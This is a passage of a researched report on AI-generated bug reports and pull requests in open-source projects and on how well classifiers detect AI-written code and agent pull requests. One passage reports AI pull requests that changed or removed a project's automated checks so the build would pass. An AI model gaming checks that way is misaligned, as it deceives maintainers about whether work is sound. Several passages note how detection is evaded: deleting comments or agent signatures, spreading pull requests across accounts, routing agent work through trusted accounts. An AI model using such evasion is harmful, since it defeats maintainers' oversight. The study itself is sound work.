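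Good reports are in some ways harder on the people who handle them than false ones, which only need to be refuted. A real flaw requires a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, and a written advisory. In July 2026 the curl team refused all vulnerability reports for a month to recover, and several other projects did the same. Since October 26 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg expects this to give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but accepts the risk because these flaws do limited harm. The change also lets outsiders read many reports, including worthless ones, as they arrive.

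### Other projects

Curl was unusual in 2025. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, and found that the number of reports to curl had risen sharply over four quarters while the numbers for Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the explanation, though the other projects paid too. Money can't have been the only cause, because a maintainer in his FOSDEM audience reported a 600% increase at a project that had never offered a bounty.

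The better reports of 2026 have spread more widely. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others saw the same trend, people from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python, Firefox and Django, said they did. So did Ruby, whose reports had not increased the year before. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers with nothing unusual to report had less reason to answer, so it can't show what share of projects is affected. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, has also noticed less slop and more valid reports, according to Briefly's *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work*, which adds that smaller teams may struggle with the volume.

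AI-written submissions have caused more trouble as security reports than as code. As of January 2026, curl had no comparable trouble with AI-written pull requests, because some 200 automated checks test each one before a person has to look at it. No such checks exist for claims written in prose. Other projects, though, have had to restrict pull requests.

### How maintainers recognized AI

Maintainers had to decide whether each report was true, and they identified AI authorship only incidentally, mostly from the style. Stenberg's list of signs includes excessive politeness, perfect English, capital letters throughout the title, emoji, many bullet points and great length. When he asked a follow-up question, the reply tended to apologize and then go off topic. A person could remove most of these signs with a little editing, or by telling the model to be brief.

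Nobody has tested how often such judgments are right, and Stenberg says the exact rate of slop is hard to assess. He put it at about 20% of submissions in July 2025 and at 30–70% in February 2026. According to his July figures, only about 5% of reports were valid, so roughly three quarters were neither valid nor recognizable slop. Some of these described ordinary bugs. Others were what he called "human slop", which differed from recognizable AI slop only in that the team couldn't tell at once that an AI had made it, though they often suspected so. The team may therefore have missed many AI-written reports, even among the bad ones.

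Maintainers usually looked more closely at a report because it was false. A maintainer who reads about a function that doesn't exist will ask how anyone could have written about it, but has no reason to ask this about a correct report. Stenberg recalls that the whole exchange over Big Sleep's report "felt very human". He knew an AI agent had probably been involved because the team that sent the report says openly that it uses one. If the same text had come from an ordinary personal account, he would have had little reason to suspect an agent.

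The 2026 reports complicate this because they are mostly accurate, yet Stenberg still finds it easy to see AI in them, chiefly from their wording and length. He has also noticed detailed duplicates that he thinks separate human authors could not have produced. Duplicates may be a more durable clue than wording or length, since editing the prose does not change which flaw a model found. But they suggest at most that two reporters used similar tools. AI use is even more common in these reports than in public code, so it does not single out any reporter.

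It is also hard to tell from the reports how independently the AI worked. Stenberg describes many reporters as go-betweens who copy his questions into a chatbot and paste back its answers. An autonomous agent with its own HackerOne account could produce the same exchange, and a maintainer who saw only the messages would have no obvious way to tell the difference. Reporters rarely name the model they used, and Stenberg says his team doesn't care which one it was.

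## AI-written pull requests that maintainers flag and restrict

Curl's automated checks spared it most of the trouble that AI-written code has caused elsewhere. In other projects, maintainers began to publicly mark unwanted pull requests as slop. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched for these marks in 10,000 of the most popular and mature projects on GitHub. They found 1,786 marked pull requests from 1,074 accounts, in only 76 projects.

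### Two years of slop labels

Some maintainers rename pull requests they consider slop, and others label them. Raskin and colleagues therefore searched for titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", and for labels such as "ai-pr" and "rejected ai". One of the researchers checked the 1,959 matches by hand and removed 173, for example because "slop" meant something else in that project or because a bot had opened the pull request. The search therefore had a precision of 91% at finding pull requests that maintainers had called slop. This figure doesn't measure how often the maintainers were right that an AI was involved.

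The earliest marked pull request dates from July 2024, and for about a year there were never more than five a month. The number rose to 13 in September 2025 and 50 in October, fell in November and December, then climbed from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May. June and July were almost as high, and the three months together make up more than half of the sample. Raskin and colleagues note that the growth coincided with the spread of coding agents, but also that "AI slop" was becoming a meme. If a maintainer wrote "low quality" on a poor pull request in 2024 and "slop" on an equally poor one in 2026, the search would show an increase.

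The median flagged pull request has one commit, touches two files and changes 37 lines. Gousios and colleagues found the same medians for commits and files in 166,884 pull requests that predate AI coding tools, so size alone would not distinguish the flagged ones. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests (0.6%), compared with about 85% in the older data, and half of the rejections came within six and a half hours. These outcomes are weak evidence about AI code in general, since maintainers usually apply the label to pull requests they have already decided to reject.

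Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and admitted it after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. In the remaining 84.5%, the label depends mostly on the maintainer's judgment. Contributors protested in 4.1% of cases, some insisting they had used no AI. Raskin and colleagues treat the low rate of protest as partial reassurance that the labels are right. This is weak evidence, because someone whose first contribution is dismissed as slop within hours may leave without protesting.

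### Reasons from failed builds to "looks AI to me"

Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions and sorted the reasons that maintainers and bots gave. They covered 1,779 pull requests; the other seven had since disappeared from GitHub. The table lists only some of these reasons, and one pull request can count under several. The middle column excludes the two projects with the most flagged pull requests, which together made up 42% of the sample.

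| Reason | Maintainers | Maintainers, without the two largest sources | Bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI had signed the work | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| The build failed | 42 | 40 | 0 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 | 10 |
| The fix did not solve the problem | 64 | 56 | 0 |
| Duplicate of another open pull request | 76 | 48 | 0 |
| The change was pointless | 92 | 73 | 0 |
| The change made no sense | 122 | 99 | 0 |
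| Breach of the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 | 0 |
| Breach of other contribution rules | 88 | 87 | 79 |
| The contributor's profile | 82 | 68 | 12 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 | 54 |
| No reason given | 439 | 100 | 0 |

Maintainers gave an AI's signature as a reason in only seven cases, while they and their bots cited a general AI-like appearance 171 times. Most of the other reasons would apply equally to a careless person's work, but a few suggest an unsupervised agent. In two of the examples, the pull request had changed or removed the project's automated checks so that the build would pass.

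According to the paper's abstract, most flagged pull requests received no explanation, but the table's 439 are only about a quarter of them. The table probably undercounts, because its reasons, including those left out here, total only 1,760. That is fewer than the number of pull requests, even though many must have had more than one reason. Either way, silence was the most common response. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue among maintainers, but some projects may have a policy of not answering, or may discuss such cases in private.

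### What the labels miss

The two largest sources are transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, with 454 flagged pull requests, and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, with 291. The median affected project had between four and five. The two also account for 339 of the 439 unexplained cases. Both have strict rules on AI. The paper cites a pull request that click rejected because the project allows no generative AI, and one that transformers rejected because the project allows none in a first contribution. A label in these projects may therefore mean only that someone broke the AI rule, even if the code was good. Removing both projects changes the disclosure rate by less than 2.2 percentage points, but the monthly totals and the ranking of reasons depend on them.

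The count by Raskin and colleagues leaves out projects that never use the word "slop". For example, Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, labels some of its most active contributors "Prolific Author", which the search terms would not match. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound, though people may have written some of the flagged work.

The sample also leaves out AI work that maintainers liked or didn't recognize. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that early AI fixes were often wrong, but that over the past year they have become roughly right. A classifier trained on slop labels would learn what annoys maintainers, and it could easily miss an agent that writes competent code.

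Some agent work is never submitted to a project's maintainers. De Icaza likes to browse the forks of his project, SwiftTerm, which are public copies where other people make their own changes. In one he found that somebody had apparently set an autonomous agent to fix all of SwiftTerm's open issues in quick succession. The fork's owner never submitted the results. The commits were public, but it took a curious maintainer who knew the project well to notice them.

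### The Linux Foundation survey

Maintainers estimate that slop is much more common than the labels suggest. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published on October 20, 2026, puts slop at 25% of incoming pull requests, and at 31% in large projects. It also reports that 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those in large projects, have seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI.

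*Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) points out that only 111 of the survey's 234 respondents answered the question about slop. Their answers were estimates, which nobody checked against their projects' records. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters, social media and partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the study. The invitation, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, asked for 15 to 20 minutes and offered a discount on training courses. People with strong feelings about AI, whether for or against, were probably more willing to spend the time.

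Accounts of the survey differ on what respondents were estimating. Carter, writing for the foundation in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, describes the 25% figure for large projects as the share of submissions that are low-quality and AI-generated. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes it as the share that are low quality *or* AI-generated, which would also include good AI work and bad human work. On Carter's reading, the total share of AI-written pull requests could be far above 25%, because the figure excludes the good ones.

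Among maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% said that reviews now take longer. Their most common concern was burnout (63%), followed by the quality of contributions (60%). There were so few respondents that a few different answers could have reversed that order.

Of the 119 respondents who answered the policy question, 35% said their project has a formal policy permitting AI, 23% said it plans to write one, 32% said it has none and doesn't plan to write one, and 10% (only about twelve people) said it bans AI contributions. A quarter of projects have no way to verify AI-assisted work. In the others, according to Zorz, maintainers mostly trust contributors they know or read the code themselves.

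Six in ten contributors surveyed said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before they submit it, though about one in five said they never mention using AI. The amount of checking they reported is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' complaints, probably because people who submit unchecked code seldom answer surveys about it.

### The queue at Apache DataFusion

Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, gives a more detailed account of one project in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. This rise alone doesn't measure how many pull requests AI sent, because a queue can also grow when reviewers slow down. But the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, which suggests that more pull requests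 were arriving.

On September 3, one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some had sent over 500 in all. Lamb concludes that nobody could have paid much attention to so many. He also often received what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes of a review comment.

This inference uses the dates and volume of an account's activity, which GitHub itself records, so deleting a credit line or rewriting a description would not affect it. But a person might prepare a dozen small fixes over a week and upload them in one evening. An operator trying to avoid notice could send one pull request a day or spread them over several accounts. A burst of activity also does not show which product was used or who operated it.

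DataFusion now runs tests in contributors' own copies of the project, using their allowance of computing time, because test jobs had sometimes waited more than seven hours to start. Its maintainers now close pull requests much sooner when the author ignores their comments or pastes in an agent's replies. They also use a script to find prolific authors.

Lamb also asks for changes much more often, even on pull requests that others have approved. One proposal began with more than 1,200 changed lines, and DataFusion merged a version with 191. He thinks AI-generated code is often correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. He adds that people's code commonly has the same faults, so these faults don't prove AI authorship either. The queue was still growing on December 1.

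### Disclosure rules and bans

The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by:" line to the commit message, naming the AI tool and model they used, according to Zorz. This is more useful to researchers than most agent signatures, which name the product but not the model. The rule relies on contributors' honesty unless maintainers can detect undeclared AI use or find other evidence of it. curl had already tried a declaration form, and people quickly stopped admitting to AI use when doing so brought them trouble.

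Bans depend even more on detection. Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, a nonprofit code-hosting platform, recently changed its terms of service to prohibit contributions generated by language models. People who respect the rule will stay away or write their own code, and maintainers can close an openly AI-written pull request without argument. But if the sender denies using AI, someone has to decide whether to believe them. Automated detectors may help, but only as far as they are accurate. A false accusation would harm someone who did nothing wrong, and the dispute over open-tv suggests how hard it can be for such a person to prove their innocence.

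Some projects restrict only certain uses of AI. In January 2026, Ghostty, a terminal program, decided to accept AI-generated contributions from outsiders only for issues that its maintainers had already approved. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, argued that agents had removed the effort that used to discourage bad submissions. Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day, so he does not object to the tools themselves.

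DataFusion declines pull requests from fully autonomous agents but accepts AI-assisted work with meaningful human oversight. A pull request's page doesn't show how much oversight there was, so Lamb and the other maintainers have to judge it from the pace of submissions and the style of the replies. An agent that waited a few hours before answering might well pass for a supervised one.

### Caps and closed projects

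GitHub has focused on tools that don't depend on identifying AI. In February 2026 it let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who can change the project directly. At about that time, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* argued that low-quality contributions were an old problem that had grown in scale. It cited the Linux kernel, which formalized its rules for submitting changes in 2004, as an example of earlier defenses.

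In June, GitHub introduced a limit on how many pull requests a user without write access may have open in a project at once. Someone who reaches the limit must close or merge one before opening another, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. By the end of that month, maintainers could also allow only collaborators to create issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026). Since August, an organization has been able to set one cap for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

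The right limit on open pull requests per user depends on the project. DataFusion chose three. GRASS, a program for working with maps and geographic data, started with 20 to avoid bothering its regular contributors, according to Choinière (2026) in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*. Choinière exempted nobody, so the limit also protects the project if someone hijacks a trusted account.

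A cap on open pull requests per account applies equally to a prolific person and an agent, so a wrong guess about who wrote the code can't affect it. But an operator can easily get around it by using more accounts. Even one account can send many pull requests, because each rejection makes room for another. If maintainers closed every pull request after six and a half hours, the median time to rejection in the slop study, an account capped at three could still send about eleven a day.

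Projects can stop AI-written pull requests from outsiders by refusing all outside contributions. In January 2026 Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing-software project tldraw, began automatically closing every outside pull request, whether or not AI had written it. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) describes other projects that refuse all external contributions and some that are quick to ban individual offenders. Refusing all outside contributions doesn't require detecting AI use, but it turns away everyone outside the project who might have sent a useful fix.

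These restrictions also change the data that researchers collect. If a project caps or refuses outside pull requests, fewer appear in its records, even if as many agents as before are working on copies of its code. A fall in visible AI activity after such a restriction would not mean that people were using agents less.

### Account history and human newcomers

Many maintainers who still accept outside work decide what to read first by looking at who sent it. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) gives priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors, and accounts that are more than a year old and have a reasonable record in other projects. It also gives priority to work that other contributors have already approved. Transformers uses a bot to flag new accounts and those that have copied an unusual number of projects within a day. Hashimoto built Vouch,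 a system in which an existing member has to vouch for a newcomer.

These filters can also shut out human beginners, who have new accounts and cannot build a record of contributions if every project requires one first. Maintainers worry about this. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that when fifteen of them met at the EuroPython conference in 2026 to talk about AI, they kept returning to the loss of human connection.

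Lamb concedes that his plan creates a chicken-and-egg problem, but he says he is only giving newcomers lower priority, not barring them, and he trusts that motivated people will find a way in. He used to put newcomers first because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. Now the project has plenty of code but too few reviewers, and longtime contributors often wait weeks for an answer because of the stream of new pull requests. He also thinks beginners can learn more from AI tools than from overworked maintainers.

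His argument about priorities is convincing for a project with 500 pull requests waiting. His claim that motivated newcomers will get through is much harder to test, because those who give up leave little trace. Ranking pull requests can also amount to refusing the lowest ones if the maintainers never reach the bottom of the queue.

Account history is a crude test for AI, because an agent may work through an experienced programmer's long-standing account. A good record also doesn't prove good intentions. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that were already trusted. An organization with an undeclared agent could submit the agent's work through its engineers' established accounts, and a filter based on account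 age and history would move that work toward the front of the queue.

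## Tests of classifiers that read only the code

An agent can work through a trusted account and its operator can delete every signature, but the agent still has to submit its code. Some researchers therefore try to judge authorship from the code alone, without using the sender, the message or the project's history. Their detectors usually classify one function or file at a time. The best make very few mistakes on code that resembles their training examples, but on other code many do no better than guessing, and some do worse.

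### Three ways to judge one function

The main methods would measure different things in a short Python function like this one:

```
def average(values):
    # Calculate the average of the values
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

One method measures how predictable the code is. A language model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. AI systems write code by choosing likely tokens, so code with a high probability may have come from an AI. But almost any author would have written the same code here. Python requires the colon after "average(values)", and "len(values)" is the obvious way to finish the last line. The grammar determines so many tokens that only a few can help distinguish one author from another.

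*Between Lines of Code* (2024) introduced DetectCodeGPT, which refines this method by inserting extra spaces and line breaks into the code and measuring how its probability changes. If adding a blank line before "return" makes a function much less probable, the original spacing was probably typical of a model. People space their code less regularly, so the same change should lower the probability of human-written code less.

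Another method measures features of style. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, tried about 30 and kept two: the share of lines that are comments (notes for human readers) and the share of words in the comments that are verbs. In the example, one line in four is a comment (0.25), and one of the comment's six words is a verb (0.17). A simple classifier learns from labeled samples which values suggest AI. Anyone can check these numbers, but deleting the comment brings both to zero.

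A neural network learns its own features from labeled samples. GPTSniffer, the detector in *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (2023), starts from CodeBERT, a network already trained on large amounts of code. Its developers trained it further on code from GitHub, labeled human, and code from ChatGPT, labeled AI. Such a network converts the tokens of a function into a long list of numbers and uses them to calculate a probability that an AI wrote it, but gives no reason for the result. If the AI samples differ from the human ones in some irrelevant way, such as the kind of problem they solve, the network may learn that difference instead.

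### The early detectors on other people's samples

Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested GPTSniffer and DetectCodeGPT on one human solution and seven AI solutions to each of 18 programming problems. Both detectors labeled almost every solution as AI-written. Djire concludes that detectors become outdated as code-writing models change.

The test is too small to establish that, and one of its results points to another cause. GPTSniffer did no better on the samples written by ChatGPT than on the rest, although it was trained on ChatGPT's code. The other AI systems in the test, such as StarCoder and CodeWhisperer, are not new either. The samples may have differed from the training data in the kind of code or in the prompts used to generate it.

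Djire also asked eight general-purpose language models whether a human or an AI had written each solution. GPT-5-mini did well when asked directly, but much worse when told to first consider the wording and purpose of the code. Gemini 3 Flash was right only 8% of the time on an equal mix of human and CodeWhisperer solutions. Reversing its answers would have made it right 92% of the time, so it could apparently tell the two groups apart but swapped the labels. The test included only 18 human solutions, so it is hard to say whether any of these results would hold elsewhere.

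### Inside and outside the training conditions

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, provided a much larger test in 2026. Its call for participants gives academic integrity, hiring and software security as reasons to detect AI code. Task 13 supplied 500,000 labeled training samples in Python, C++ and Java, all solutions to algorithmic problems. The test set added five more programming languages, as well as research and production code.

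The organizers ranked entries by *macro F1*. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 for AI code and the F1 for human code, so a detector can't score well by giving everything the same label. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when the two classes are equally common.

In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) tried to keep their network from relying on superficial clues. They replaced all names, text and numbers with placeholders in some training samples, and hid random tokens or inserted ordinary prose in others. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) built a related benchmark of two million samples from people and 77 AI models, and tested a range of detectors on it. The table compares macro F1 on familiar and unfamiliar code.

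| Detector | Code like the training samples | New languages and kinds of code |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, a neural network (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| CodeT5+, a neural network (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Two comment features and one syntax feature (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| UniXcoder, a neural network with altered training samples (Chauhan and Nur) | 0.99 | 0.85 |
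| Average of the detectors in AICD Bench (Orel and colleagues) | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The style features lost little accuracy on unfamiliar code, but their accuracy was already low. Chauhan and Nur's result is the most encouraging, though their figures are slightly inconsistent. They report 89% accuracy, but the precision and recall they give for each class imply 85%, with about half the test samples coming from AI.

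A detector that scores far below 0.5 is consistently wrong in one direction, usually by labeling human code as AI. G, M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained CodeBERT to near-perfect scores and then tested it on new languages and kinds of code. It still flagged 88% of the AI samples, but only 22% of the samples it flagged were AI. In AICD Bench, the scores of the simplest baselines imply that about 22% of the test samples came from AI, so labeling everything AI would score 0.18. Six of the nine detectors that did not use neural networks scored exactly 0.18. Some human samples were misclassified by every detector in the benchmark, but no AI sample was, which also suggests a bias toward the AI label.

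One cause is the mix of languages. About 91% of the SemEval training samples are Python, where indentation is part of the grammar. Yotkova and colleagues suspect that networks learned indentation patterns that mean little in C# or JavaScript. A change in the kind of code seems to matter more. In AICD Bench, detectors averaged 0.42 on new languages when the code still solved algorithmic problems, but only 0.20 on research or general software code in familiar languages. The networks had relied too heavily on the standard openings of contest solutions, and they often classified human code as AI-written when it contained explanatory text, such as the comments common in research code.

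Part of the fall comes from a badly placed threshold. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, adapted Google's language model Gemma 3 and at first scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. When they counted a sample as AI only if the model gave that a probability of 1, the same model scored 0.70, which placed them tenth of 81. The model had evidently ranked many samples correctly. But an investigator looking at an unfamiliar company's code would have no labeled samples for finding the right threshold.

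### Newer models and files with two authors

The best recent test on new AI models is in *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 described a human-written file, and one of four models, including Claude Opus 5, wrote a new file from the description alone. Because the second model did not have access to the original, a detector could not succeed just by spotting signs of rewriting.

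Six methods based on predictability did no better than chance, with an average ROC AUC between 0.48 and 0.52. Xu and colleagues' own method uses a comparison instead. They trained one version of a small language model on AI code and another on human code, and for each token they take

score = log(probability in the AI version ÷ probability in the human version).

In the function above, the colon would be almost certain in both versions, so it would score about zero. If the word "Calculate" were four times as probable in the AI version, it would score log 4. The file's score is the average over all its tokens. Scoring tokens this way removes the main flaw of the predictability method, because a token that every author would write no longer counts.

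With the threshold set to flag 1% of human files, the method found 47% of the files written wholly or partly by AI. It did as well on files from four models absent from its training data (macro F1 of 0.89) as on files from the models it was trained on. This is some evidence that such detectors don't go out of date quickly, although all these models were fairly recent and received the same kind of instructions. It also suggests that a detector could recognize an unknown agent's code as AI-written if the agent wrote whole files.

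Files that mixed human and AI code were much harder to classify. Macro F1 fell to 0.50 when a model completed a file that a person had begun, and to 0.45 when it filled gaps in the middle. Labelling every file human would have scored about 0.39. A short AI passage has little effect on a file's average, and a model that continues human code tends to copy its names and layout. Coding agents often change only a few lines in a mature project, so real commits are likely to be harder to classify than complete files. On a separate benchmark where the typical AI passage was two lines long, the method's ROC AUC for identifying individual AI lines was only 0.59.

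Many projects run a *formatter*, a program that rewrites spacing and line breaks in one standard style. This would make a detector like DetectCodeGPT less accurate, because it depends on spacing, but Xu and colleagues' method lost only 3.5 points of ROC AUC when they removed all differences in formatting. Removing comments also lowered ROC AUC by about 3.5 points, but it reduced the share of AI files found at the strict threshold from 47% to 21%. An operator could delete an agent's comments with a simple script, and in some projects nobody would find it odd that they were missing.

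The method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from projects created before 2022. However, the rate for the worst programming language was about ten times the average, and the method flagged 17% of lines when it judged them individually.

It also did poorly on samples from other researchers. On DroidCollection, an earlier dataset from Orel's group, no detector that Xu and colleagues tried had a ROC AUC above 0.73 until they retrained it on that dataset. The best then reached 0.996. They conclude that most of what detectors learn is specific to how the samples were produced. That seems a better explanation of the near-perfect scores in this field than any general difference between human and AI code. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that detectors of AI-written prose had already shown a similar weakness when the model changed.

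AI code is even harder to detect when it has been deliberately made to look human. *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where part of Orel's group works, reports that the commercial detector GPTZero found only about a tenth of such code.

### Short functions and the names of models

A short function gives a classifier less evidence than a long file. When Chauhan and Nur shortened their samples from 512 tokens to 64, macro F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. But they tested on code like the training samples, where detection is easiest, and the averaging function above has well under 64 tokens.

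Two of their detector's mistakes show how little evidence the code can provide. It classified a two-line sorting function written by a person as AI-written, apparently because the code was concise and had no comments. It classified a GPT-4 function that adds numbers as human-written, apparently because the comments made it look like a tutorial. Yotkova and colleagues, by contrast, had used comments as a sign of AI.

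Detectors are much worse at identifying which model wrote the code. Orel and colleagues tested detectors on assigning samples to people or to one of 11 families of models. The average macro F1 was 0.15 for models whose code was in the training data. It was 0.05 for other models from the same families, about the score expected from random guessing. The best detector classified nearly half of the code from the StarCoder family as human-written. An organization's secret model might belong to none of these families, so this method could hardly distinguish it from the commercial products that other organizations use.

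### A share of Python functions, by country

The best-known use of such a detector on GitHub is *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how much new Python code AI was writing in six countries but didn't try to identify anyone.

The researchers began with about 4,000 functions written by people. Most were from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, and the rest came from two sets of programming problems used to test AI models. For each function, they had one language model describe in English what it did and a second write a new function from the description. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. Each human function had an AI counterpart with the same purpose, so the classifier could not succeed by learning which topics people and AI write about.

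Daniotti and colleagues trained GraphCodeBERT on four fifths of the samples and tested it on the rest. Its ROC AUC was 0.964, so in about 4% of random pairs of one human and one AI function, it ranked the human function as more AI-like. The test samples came from the same sources and the same three models as the training samples, and GraphCodeBERT's score fell to 0.25 in Yotkova and colleagues' test. Daniotti and colleagues avoided some of that trouble by using only Python, but GitHub contains many other kinds of Python code and the output of many other models.

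They then ran the classifier on functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, and corrected the flagged share for the classifier's known error rates. The final version, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The US share was about 5% in 2022, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. The share was 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The data end around the turn of 2025, before most of the growth in coding agents, so these figures are far out of date.

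### Why a weak classifier can estimate a share

Suppose a classifier flags 85% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones. Among a million functions, of which AI wrote 300,000, it will flag about 255,000 AI functions and 70,000 human ones. More than a fifth of the flags are wrong, so a single flag isn't enough evidence to accuse a developer. But the total can be used to estimate the share of functions AI wrote. The classifier flagged 32.5% of the functions, which, with these error rates, fits only a true share of 30%. It would have flagged 25% if AI had written a fifth of them and 40% if AI had written two fifths. Over a million functions, chance errors barely affect this estimate.

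Collecting more data would neither reveal nor correct a wrong error rate. If the classifier actually flagged 15% of human functions, the same 325,000 flags would mean that AI wrote 25% of the code. Daniotti and colleagues have a partial check on the error rate, because their estimate for the United States in 2020, when there was hardly any AI code, is about zero. They have no such check for 2024. People may since have picked up habits from AI tools, which would make the 2024 estimate too high. The classifier may also have missed code from models unlike the three in its training data, which would make the estimate too low.

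The rise in AI's share is more certain than its level. In the example, if the true share had stayed at 5%, the rate of false flags would have had to rise from 10% to about 29% to produce an apparent share of 29%. Comparisons between countries are less certain because the correction assumes the same error rates everywhere. The one-point gap between France and Germany is not evidence of a real difference. The gap between the United States and China is probably real, but it would look larger than it is if Chinese developers more often used models missing from the classifier's training data.

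An investigator could apply the same method to all of one company's public code. The company's code from before 2021 would show how often the classifier mistakes its programmers' work for AI code. But nobody outside the company could measure how much of an undeclared agent's code the classifier misses, because that would require samples known to come from the agent.

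## Tests on pull requests and commits with the signature removed

Three studies from 2026 use the titles and descriptions of pull requests, the commit messages, and the number of files and lines changed, all of which a code-only detector leaves out. Their tasks range from telling five known agents apart to finding an unfamiliar agent's commits among more than two million human ones. Scores fall as the tasks become harder and closer to what an investigator would face.

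### Five known agents and no people

Ghaleb's January study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, used 33,580 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code. Ghaleb calculated 41 features of each pull request, such as the length of its description and the share of its commit messages with several lines. Ghaleb then trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to identify the agent from these features.

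The result was a weighted F1 of 97.2%. For a single agent,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

When the program attributed a pull request to Claude Code, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests, for an F1 of 0.67. Weighted F1 is an average that weights each agent's score by its number of pull requests, so Codex, which supplied 65% of them and scored 0.99, largely determines the result. The unweighted average for the five agents would be 0.89.

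None of the pull requests in the test came from people. The program could only output one of the five agents, so it would have assigned a person's pull request to the agent whose work it most resembled. The paper nevertheless concludes that its fingerprints can be used to detect agent code that people submit under their own names, a task it did not test.

The paper also does not describe removing signatures before calculating the features. The most important feature was the share of multi-line commit messages, and a "Co-Authored-By" line turns a one-line message into a multi-line one. When Ghaleb deleted such lines in a later study, *AgenTag*, the share of multi-line messages fell from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin. The January program was therefore partly recognizing agents by their signatures.

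The later study also found that Codex writes the shortest messages, although in January it had seemed to stand out for detailed, multi-line ones. The importance score showed only that the feature helped to identify Codex, and Ghaleb wrongly guessed that Codex's messages were longer rather than shorter.

### Agents and people in equal numbers

For *AgenTag*, published in August, Ghaleb removed the agents' marks in three steps: first credit lines, then links to the tools and standard template text, and finally the tools' names in ordinary sentences. Before this, the agent's name appeared somewhere in all of the pull requests by Claude Code, 98% of those by Copilot and by Devin, and 83% of those by Codex.

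Even so, removing the marks lowered the weighted F1 for naming the agent only from 0.97 to 0.95. Copilot, for example, opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", which identifies it without naming it. The exception was Claude Code, whose F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.45, so switching off its credit line hides it much better than the same step would hide Copilot.

Ghaleb then added human pull requests. AIDev lists 6,618 of these but lacks their commit messages and code, so Ghaleb collected both from GitHub for 6,403 of them. Ghaleb trained a neural network to place pull requests of the same class close together, then assigned each new one to the class with the nearest center. The samples had equal numbers of agent and human pull requests.

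F1 was 0.89 with all the information available, 0.85 with the title and description alone, and 0.65 with the code alone. The choice of projects might account for some of this performance, because AIDev's human pull requests came from projects with more than 500 stars and its agent ones from projects with more than 100. When Ghaleb required more than 500 stars for both, F1 was 0.86.

Ghaleb also ran a stricter test on only the 810 projects that had both kinds of pull request, with separate projects for training and testing. The detector that reads titles and descriptions scored 0.81. Ghaleb gives no figure from this test for the full detector, so 0.81 is the best available guide to how well the method works on an unfamiliar project.

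### Unfamiliar to the detector, but compared with other agents

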